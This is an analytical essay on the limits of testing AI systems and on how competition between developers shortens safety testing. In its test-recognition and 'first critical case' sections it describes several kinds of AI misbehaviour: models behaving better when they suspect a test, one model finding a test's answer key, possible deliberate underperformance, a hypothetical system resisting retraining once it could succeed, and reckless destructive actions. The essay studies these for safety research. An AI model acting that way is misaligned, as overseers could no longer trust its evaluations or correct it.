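Anthropic's sandbox test had about 1,800 scenarios. If a model had passed all of them, the result would have supported a failure rate below one in 600. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million clean runs. Even that rate might be too high for a popular product, since a billion uses would still produce about a thousand failures. The true rate may be much lower than the limit the clean runs support, or even zero, but the runs can't show whether it is.

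Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago, because a common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what testing could show about software that has to meet such a requirement. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program runs for another *t* hours after t₀ clean hours is

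t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and one chance in ten of lasting another 9,000. The tester would have to observe a billion clean hours before the program had an even chance of lasting a billion more, and that would take a single unit about 114,000 years.

The same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a target ten times stricter, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they calculated that testing one unit until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years. With 10,000 units, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

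Testing finds the common bugs first, so the rest take longer to appear. Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to extrapolate how reliability improves as testers repair faults. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to meet the target, and finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

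AI developers have an advantage over the aircraft engineers because they can run many copies at once and simulate tasks faster than real time. Butler and Finelli found that such a speed-up can greatly shorten testing. For a system that receives one input a month, testers who need a tenth of a second per input could finish in 16 days. A developer could plausibly run three million short conversations, but testing is much more expensive for long, open-ended projects, where the argument that AI will seek power is strongest. GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts at the British institute's hardest hacking test cost about $168 each, so three million of them would cost about $500 million.

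Money and computers can supply more runs, but they can't make the formula's assumptions true.

### Unfamiliar situations and repeated ones

The formula applies only to the kinds of situation that the testers sampled. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another. An engineer can test a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry and be confident about lighter loads. This seldom works for software, because it fails on particular combinations of events rather than under too much of any one stress.

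Suppose one real task in 10,000 is of a kind no tester thought of, and the system fails on 1% of those. It then fails on one real task in a million, but the testers could run three billion tests without seeing a failure. The tuberculosis system had this problem, since its simulator contained no database to tamper with. Developers can make tests more like real use by taking test cases from records of it. But those records come from older models, and customers give a more capable model new kinds of work and more access.

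The runs may also not be independent. Suppose testers write 300 scenarios and run each one 10,000 times, for three million runs in total. A clean record would support a failure rate below one in a million on those 300 scenarios, but it would show only that fewer than about 1% of new scenarios of the same general kind are likely to cause trouble.

Failures after release can cluster too, because all copies of a program share its flaws. Littlewood and Strigini mention that American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until January 15, 1990, when there was a large outage. The switches ran the same faulty software, and each one that failed could set off failures in others. A thousand AI failures that might be a nuisance if spread over a year could be a disaster if they all happened in one afternoon. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also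 influenced each other, so their failures were not independent.

### When the system recognizes the test

Test recognition is an AI's ability to tell when it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its test record will be cleaner than its ordinary conduct. A model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has real consequences, or use its knowledge of the test to score higher. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a model that guessed it was taking a particular published test and found the answer key.

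When an automated auditor examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, the model objected to being tested or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. Earlier models did this far less often. When Sonnet 4.5 recognized a test, it generally behaved unusually well. Anthropic suspected a fairly innocent cause, that recognizing a test makes the model pay more attention to its ethical principles. But the company could not rule out that recognizing tests partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

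Checking only a model's written output can miss most of the cases in which it recognizes a test. In April 2026, Anthropic also searched Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity for signs that the model suspected a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results, reports such signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioral tests. Of individual conversation turns, 6.5% showed internal signs of suspicion that the output didn't mention, 1.1% contained stated suspicion, and 9.4% were unclear.

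*The Evaluation Differential* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion of being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one evaluation, a count that excludes any unspoken suspicion. These percentages come from different tests and counting methods, so they do not form a trend. Anthropic's comparisons between its own models are better evidence of a trend. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion significantly more often than earlier models, and in November Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did so more than any other recent Claude. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news report, quotes the company as expecting the problem to grow as models become more capable.

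In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models from different developers by asking them to sort 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured performance. The share of "test" answers became the transcript's score. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript would score higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect sorting 1.

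| Developer | Oldest model in the study | Newest model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Google | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| OpenAI | 0.78 | 0.83 |

These models are all older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The study measured whether models can recognize a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on how often models would notice a test unprompted. That limit holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The real transcripts came from public collections and may not resemble any company's traffic.

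The models also often mistook real use for a test. In a side experiment with six models, genuine coding sessions received an average score of about 0.5, so the models made this mistake about half the time. If a model behaves well whenever it classifies a session as a test, such mistakes would improve its behavior in real use. But a model that classifies real work as a simulation might also handle a real hospital's records recklessly.

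Training can make the problem worse. *The Evaluation Differential* describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming reduced covert misbehavior but also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognizing tests. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledged that the company's models may notice tests more consistently than its researchers think. The report also considered whether a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release or to attract less monitoring.

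How much test recognition weakens the evidence from a clean record depends on which tests a model recognizes. If it recognizes 29% of them at random and behaves perfectly in those, three million clean runs count as about 2.1 million, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises only from 1 to 1.4 in a million. If it recognizes 99%, they count as 30,000 runs, and the limit rises to 1 in 10,000. But recognition is probably not random. Tests that give a model the chance to do something drastic are often the most contrived, so a model could recognize 29% of tests overall but nearly all of these.

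### The first critical case

Even realistic, independent tests that no model could recognize as tests could not show what a system too weak to seize control would do if it were strong enough.

Suppose the tuberculosis system would resist retraining only if it had a better than even chance of success. Early versions have a 1% chance, so they cooperate in tests and in real clinics, and the clean record grows to millions of runs. Then a new version has a 60% chance, so it resists. All of the clean runs came from versions that had little chance of resisting successfully, and a system with exactly the goal its developers intended would have produced the same record.

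Testers could try to stage a false opportunity for an AI system to take over. The test would be informative only if it fooled a system capable of taking over, and each company's newer models have been better at spotting tests. A real opportunity would be more convincing, but if the system took it, the test would cause the disaster. Replicators present a similar difficulty, because we could learn nothing about the first leak of machines that can survive outdoors from any number of harmless leaks of machines that can't.

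Weak systems may overestimate their chances of getting away with something harmful and try it too early, which would give people a warning. This is a good reason to take small incidents seriously, and current agents do attempt things that people soon discover. But developers respond to such incidents by training the behavior away. The later record would be clean whether the training removed the system's reason for trying or only taught it to wait for a better chance.

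An argument for safety that relies on a system's weakness therefore holds only while the system stays weak. Denar.mk reports that Mythos 5.2 was better at covert action than earlier Claude models in several evaluations, particularly when overseers could not see its reasoning. Anthropic still thought it could rely on catching harmful actions in high-stakes situations, because the model's absolute performance was low. That argument is fair for Mythos 5.2, but each improvement weakens it for later models.

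Sudden changes are also a problem for tests of dangerous abilities, even if the AI has no hostile goal. In November 2026 Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.2 could help experts with original biology that might lead to novel weapons. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report has yet scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its higher threshold for biology.

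Mowshowitz agreed with that decision, but expects that someone will eventually overcome the weaknesses that hold these models back, and was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". This doubt seems justified, because a plan's feasibility score may stay low through several generations of models while one essential element is missing, then jump when a model supplies it. Anthropic has acknowledged a similar difficulty, telling investors that it had sometimes recognized a significant acceleration in its own research only after it occurred, and that this could happen again.

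### Forecasts and internal evidence

Developers can learn more from each run by measuring how close the system came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful response, even when it had not produced one. They then studied how the highest probabilities grew as they added prompts.

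Suppose the most dangerous of 1,000 prompts has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful response, and the most dangerous of 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If the trend continues, the most dangerous of ten million prompts will have a 1 in 100 chance. A developer who saw no harmful responses in testing could therefore expect some after release. Jones and colleagues reported successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested.

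This improves on counting failures because it can reveal a problem that 3/n would not. But it assumes that the additional prompts resemble the first ones. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about the statistical models of their time, which they called sophisticated forms of extrapolation. A trend in the behavior of systems that can't seize control may not continue once one of them can.

Looking inside a model may help more with that problem, because researchers can sometimes learn why it behaved well, which they can't learn by counting clean runs. Anthropic's researchers found patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent suspicion of a test, so they suppressed those patterns and ran the tests again. Transformer reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so test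 recognition accounted for some of its improvement but not all.

Using such methods, Anthropic also reported that when Claude Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, its internal activity indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules. However, researchers can look only for patterns they know how to identify, so not finding one is weak evidence that the model has no hostile goal. Outsiders usually can't check, because companies keep the internals of their best models private.

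### Combining evidence in a safety case

No single method is enough, so developers combine several in a safety case. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, distinguishes four arguments: that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls can stop it, that it is trustworthy despite having the ability, and that credible AI advisers vouch for it. Tests of ability can support the claim that a system is too weak, but that argument fails once a system could cause a catastrophe. Developers then have to rely more on controls and trustworthiness, and a clean record is poor evidence of trustworthiness if the system can recognize tests.

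Suppose developers are 90% sure that their system has the intended goal, and that a system with a hostile goal would pass their tests 80% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is hostile falls only from 10% to 8.2%. If they also examine its internals with a method that would independently catch half of hostile systems, and find nothing, the chance falls to 4.3%. To reduce it to one in a million, they would need a set of checks that a hostile system had only about one chance in 100,000 of passing.

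Littlewood and Strigini concluded that, for aircraft software, combining a successful test with a good development process gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. If a company's method has worked *n* times out of *n*, and we had no prior opinion about it, the chance that it works next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models, the chance that the next one is unsafe is therefore one in twelve.

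The separate checks also have to fail independently. Engineers once hoped to get extremely reliable software by having separate teams write the same program and taking the majority answer. Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify assuming that the versions fail independently. In experiments, the gain was much smaller than independence would imply, partly because inputs that are difficult for one program tend to be difficult for others. An AI that monitors a similar AI may have the same weakness. Anthropic's evidence about Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 is more varied. According to Help Net Security, it includes monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside tests and interpretability research, which examines a model's internals. But if a model understands its overseers well enough, it might mislead them in more than one of these checks.

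Engineers can also avoid needing so much confidence in software. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to have separate protection. Developers who applied this approach to AI would assume that the model will sometimes do the wrong thing, however clean its record, and would rely on simpler barriers that people can examine more thoroughly.

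### Releasing in stages

Developers can also begin with a small release and expand it if nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's separate releases of Fable and Mythos follow this pattern. In June 2026 it at first gave Claude Mythos 5 only to selected partners, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Under a U.S. executive order from the same month, developers who take part give the government access to models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The article objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It recommends using independent assessors.

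A staged release provides more trials under more realistic conditions. After a million clean uses, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below three in a million. If the next stage has ten million uses, there could still be about 30 failures, but the developer would see them before the system reached a billion uses. This works well for faults such as flattery, where each failure does limited harm and people notice it. But if a single failure could be irreversible, each new stage risks causing one.

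The developer must also be able to withdraw the system. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that Anthropic suspended access to both models on June 12, 2026, following a government export-control directive. They had been released less than two weeks earlier. So a company can quickly shut off a model that runs on computers it controls, but it cannot recall one that others have downloaded or that has copied itself elsewhere. A replicator that can live outdoors would spread beyond any limited release, and its developer would have no way to switch it off.

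Withdrawal also depends on noticing trouble early enough, and the reasons for doubting clean tests apply to monitoring too. Kumari reports that Anthropic's models may understand how people oversee them better than researchers believe, which would make it easier for the models to exploit gaps. The early stages of a release may also be safe only because the system has little power. A tuberculosis system on trial in two districts controls two small budgets and has many people watching it. It may have no realistic way to resist them until the ministry, encouraged by the successful trial, puts it in charge nationwide.

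## How competition between developers cuts testing short

Longer tests, staged releases and searches through a model's internals all take time, and a developer with a close competitor may lose customers while it waits. If two companies want the ministry's tuberculosis contract, the one that adds six months of trials may lose it to the other. Such a contest is a race, meaning that the first to finish is rewarded and safety work slows a developer down.

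### Ability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of this race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions.

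Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. The variable *e* is the share of the value that a team loses when a rival beats it.

Suppose every team knows the others' abilities, and the leader is ahead of its closest rival by Δ. The rival can still win, but only if its safety is lower than the leader's by more than Δ. If the leader's safety is *s*, accepting defeat is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the rival on average, and undercutting the leader is worth just under *s* − Δ. Accepting defeat is at least as good as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader wants its AI to succeed, so it takes as many precautions as it can without giving the rival a reason to undercut it:

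s = Δ/e

or complete safety, if Δ is larger than *e*.

With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. The rival's expected payoff is then 0.2 whether it accepts defeat or undercuts the leader on safety. If the leader had chosen 0.6, the rival's expected payoff would have been 0.3 from accepting defeat and almost 0.4 from undercutting, so it would have undercut.

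Both teams understand the danger, and neither is reckless. If both could commit to complete safety, the leader would still win, and its expected value would rise from 0.4 to 1, while the loser's would rise from 0.2 to 0.5. They end up with a 60% chance of disaster because neither can rely on the other to keep that commitment.

The outcome also depends on how many teams there are and what they know. With abilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, and an *e* of 1 (so that losing is as bad as a disaster), the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks:

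| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's ability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually means more danger. A team that knows no team's ability, including its own, puts its chance of winning at one in *n*, so the more teams there are, the less often it expects its own precautions to matter. The exception is when teams know only their own ability and abilities vary widely, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Less hostility between teams always lowers the risk. With five teams and publicly known abilities, reducing *e* from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 67% to 45%.

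More surprisingly, knowing about a rival's progress makes things worse. A team that would otherwise have kept its precautions has to cut them to stay ahead once it learns that a rival is close behind.

The model is highly simplified, with one finish line, one decision per team and a fixed tradeoff between safety and speed. The danger disappears if making a system safer doesn't slow its development, as with the fixed nanofactory described earlier.

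### When restraint pays

Real developers make many decisions and can react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady pace, slower than the companies' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced company is ahead of that knowledge, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. The companies consider only this loss of profits, not the harm to anyone else.

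Even they may hold back. Keeping pace with safety is better for both than racing if the rate of disaster while racing, suitably averaged, is above

(1 − g) × growth

where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed, and growth is how fast profits rise when both race. If profits would grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half of top speed, the threshold is 10% a year. At 9% a year, two companies that cared only about profit would still prefer to race.

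Among the simple outcomes that Fudenberg and Koh mainly study, only racing is stable when the hazard is low. When the hazard is high, only pacing is stable, and the leader stops until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels, both outcomes are stable, so each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model. A company that can develop for some time before its rival sees the result can build a larger lead before the rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. The 2013 model gave nearly the opposite result because its teams decide only once, so learning that a race is close can only push them to take risks. Companies in the newer model can respond to what they see, so visibility helps to enforce restraint. AI developers release new systems every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and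 Koh's result is probably the better guide, though news of a rival's breakthrough could still cause the kind of panic that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

### An experiment with 338 people

Evidence about how people behave in such races is scarce. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online, and each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward a step and a half and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, many times what a round paid.

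A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, reaching a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% if they chose it in every round. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The main analysis covered 338 participants. Before the experiment, the researchers had registered two predictions, and neither held. People under the 90% cap did not choose Safe significantly more often than people under the 60% cap, and a separate test of their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. (The researchers added the 10% cap later.)

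The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that people responded to their rival's last move. Among people who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. People who had fallen behind also seemed to take more risks. This effect was statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113), so "drives" in the paper's title is too strong.

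Because the researchers chose these analyses after seeing the data, someone should repeat them with new participants. The experiment also can't show that competition itself makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. A setback harmed only the person who took the risk, whereas an AI accident would harm many others. The result about copying is still plausible, since it matches what researchers have long seen in repeated games of cooperation. If it holds for companies, one developer's shortcut could spread to others that would not have been the first to take it.

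### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, attempts to calculate how much time competition might take away. The calculation covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future earnings of all of them. These are some of the results:

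| Case | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs, common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, common rule with no such limit | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months, the 75% and the three labs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the competition so that the labs would choose the speed the scenario assumes. The 69 months follow from those inputs and from assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Under the common rule, labs put only 0.06% of their computing into making AI more capable, which is close to a complete halt. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of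 75%, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%, so the labs have much less to gain from agreeing.

The reasoning is more useful than the totals. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the hazard by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is what a lab loses per month by earning its money later, κ measures how much a month's head start improves its odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. Each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it adds, which is why *r* is multiplied by *N*. With Gan's numbers, the total is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3%. Labs under a common rule would accept the month for a reduction of 0.25%, because waiting together costs none of them its place. Delays that cut the hazard by 1% or 5% a month would therefore benefit the labs as a group, but no racing lab would choose them.

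### Shorter tests and weaker promises

These models assume that competition reduces safety work. Direct evidence that this has happened comes from a few cases, some better documented than others.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving people only days to test its newest models. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says that the *Financial Times* relied on eight people familiar with the work, and that testing had also become less thorough. The sources were anonymous, and better tools might let testers do more in a week than they once did in a month. But SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026, as described earlier, which suggests that outside testers still get weeks rather than months,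 even for a far more capable model.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk that month. The change may have had nothing to do with competition.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated a public commitment from 2023 not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. The third version, released in February 2026, dropped this commitment (Anthropic, 2026), and the company gave its reasons in writing. Firstpost reports that Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and Semafor quotes an executive who saw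 no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that once AI can automate AI research, every developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic's own plan includes keeping logs of all critical development work, assessing its models' behavior and publishing reports that an outside expert reviews. Unlike the recommendation, most of this plan describes work for the company to do and doesn't set a standard that a model could fail.

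Anthropic justifies the change by saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. That is possible but not obvious. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows to the common-rule pace, the others slow down a little too, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. The model leaves out Anthropic's main concern, that a lab which falls behind can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems.

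Anthropic has also promised to follow its industry recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This resembles the strategy of participants who chose Safe after their rival did. Conditional promises can sustain cooperation once every company is keeping them, but one company has to act first, and each has to be able to see what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh's result about hidden capabilities is a reason to doubt that companies can observe each other well enough.

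Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its word, and that some no longer trust any lab's commitments. Mowshowitz considers competitive pressure an oversimplified explanation of the policy change, though not a wrong one.

People inside the companies now describe the same pressure. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the U.S. government to help build the tools to slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any lab from slowing down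 alone. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of racing toward systems that may be impossible to control.

Such statements deserve weight because the signatories would profit from moving fast. But a company that says only governments can slow the race also has an excuse for not slowing down. Companies' actions are better evidence, and they are mixed. OpenAI paused some of its training after the break-in at Hugging Face. However, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the New York legislator Alex Bores, who pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills that would require outside audits.

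### What customers and courts reward

Competition can also favor safety. Car makers, for example, compete partly on crash-test results. Businesses don't want an AI agent that deletes their files or hides unfinished work, so a developer that tests well may win their contracts. A company that causes harm may also have to pay damages, and a public accident can ruin its reputation.

The race model can include this. Suppose customers' preference for safe products makes up for half of the speed lost to precautions. The leader's advantage then counts double, and in the earlier example the leader's safety level rises from 0.4 to 0.8, so the risk falls from 60% to 20%. If customers' preference made up for all of the lost speed, no team would have any reason to cut precautions. Gan's results may be too pessimistic for a related reason, because the labs in that model care only about what they earn after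 the takeoff, not about earlier revenue from customers.

Markets reward developers for fixing common, visible faults, but do much less to encourage testing for rare disasters, which takes longest. A customer who gives an agent 1,000 tasks will notice if it cheats on 4% of them, but will almost certainly never see a failure that happens once in a million tasks, and can't tell whether a developer has tested for it.

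Damages have a similar limit. No court would be left to award them after an existential catastrophe, and even after a smaller accident, a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would do $20 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $5 billion, so on financial grounds alone they would spend no more than that to remove the risk.

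Amodei makes a related point in a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes. He grants that learning to steer models has some commercial benefits, but expects the race between developers to make it harder and harder to focus on the danger of AI acting on its own. He concludes that the only solution is legislation.

### Rules on release

American governments and companies adopted several measures in 2025 and 2026:

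| Measure | Whom it binds | What it covers | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Federal agencies; developers may volunteer | Hacking ability | Up to 30 days, with no minimum |
| Unpublished testing framework, August 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Hacking ability of closed models, shortly before launch | Reportedly up to 30 days |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies, without legal force | Whether each company's own controls work | None |
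| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier AI developers | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | None |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Large frontier AI developers | Similar duties, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | None |

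The executive order discussed earlier, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), comes closest to protecting time for testing. But it sets only a maximum of 30 days for early government access to models, so a developer that allows one day, or none, breaks no rule. The order also states that it does not authorize any requirement for a license or advance approval. It covers only hacking, so it would not cover a model with a hidden goal and modest hacking skills.

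Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that earlier drafts of the order set a review period of 90 days, not 30. According to PPC Land, Donald Trump had planned to sign a draft with the longer period in May but delayed after objections from industry, including from the investor and former White House adviser David Sacks. Only about two months separated OpenAI's last two flagship models, so a 90-day review could have lasted longer than a model's time as the newest flagship. This makes the developers' objections understandable, but it also shows how little time the current pace leaves for serious outside testing.

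Officials met the order's August deadline for finishing the framework, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House chose not to publish it, so its contents are known only from people who attended the meetings. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models and seems to leave out open-weight ones, which anyone can download. It also reportedly calls for companies to provide versions as close to launch as possible. This would let testers examine nearly the same system that customers get, but they would find any serious fault close to launch, when correcting it would be most expensive.

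During the review, the government would reportedly hold the model in a secure environment and limit access by the company's own employees. This could matter more than the 30 days. If the report is accurate, a developer would gain less by rushing, because it could not freely use the new model in its own research while it waited. The restriction might also discourage developers from volunteering for the review.

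A developer will more readily wait 30 days if it can see its competitors waiting too, but the framework's secrecy keeps outsiders from checking whether anyone is. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework. The Federation of American Scientists recommends independent assessors from federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's, which don't depend on developers for money. An extra assessor would add time, however.

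The government has sometimes gone further than its voluntary rules, as with the June export-control directive on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials worked with the company to strengthen security before the two models returned. This gave one developer more time to work on its models. But a measure applied to one company, without published criteria, does not assure that company that its rivals will face the same delay.

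In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check their controls, hire an independent auditor, and put a board committee in charge. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who checks its work and how. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

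Independent auditors could still catch failures such as OpenAI's missing monitors at the time of the Hugging Face break-in. Gan objects that the accord places no limit on speed. If every lab in the model raises safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs respond by also putting more into capabilities, and the risk falls only from 75% to 53.6%. With the same amount of safety research and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4.1%. The labs' response depends on Gan's assumptions, but the mechanism is familiar from driving, where people with better brakes may drive faster.

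The state laws bind companies whether they agree or not. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the main duties of developers in New York are to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. California allows 15 days for incident reports and protects whistleblowers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits.

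These duties make it harder to cut testing quietly, but a company can still cut it openly. A developer required to publish its framework can publish one that promises no particular amount of testing, and Anthropic's revision shows that companies do rewrite their frameworks when competition increases. For the smallest developer that the New York law covers, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. A yearly audit could expose a pattern of rushed tests, but at the current pace a developer might release several new models between audits.

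None of these measures guarantees any time for testing. A law could do so by requiring every developer to wait a fixed time, such as 60 days, between giving a finished model to independent testers and releasing it. If one company finishes on March 1 and its rival on March 15, they can release on April 30 and May 14, and the first company keeps its two-week lead. Neither loses customers to the other by testing properly, so the main commercial reason to rush the tests disappears. Anthropic's policy supports a stricter rule, under which third parties would decide whether each developer's argument for safety is good enough.

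A waiting period would delay releases without slowing the work inside companies, so the rule would also have to cover internal use, which is harder to observe. Gan points out that a company would still improve its odds of winning by secretly breaking a common rule, so inspectors would need some way to see how the largest data centers are being used. And an American law would not bind developers in countries whose governments see AI as a source of military power.

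## How military rivalry and war weaken testing

A waiting period could hold back two companies because one government can punish either of them for cheating, but no government has that power over two hostile states. Each state has to guess what the other is building, and if it guesses wrong it may lose a war, whereas a company might lose only a contract. Military rivalry also damages testing in ways that have little to do with haste.

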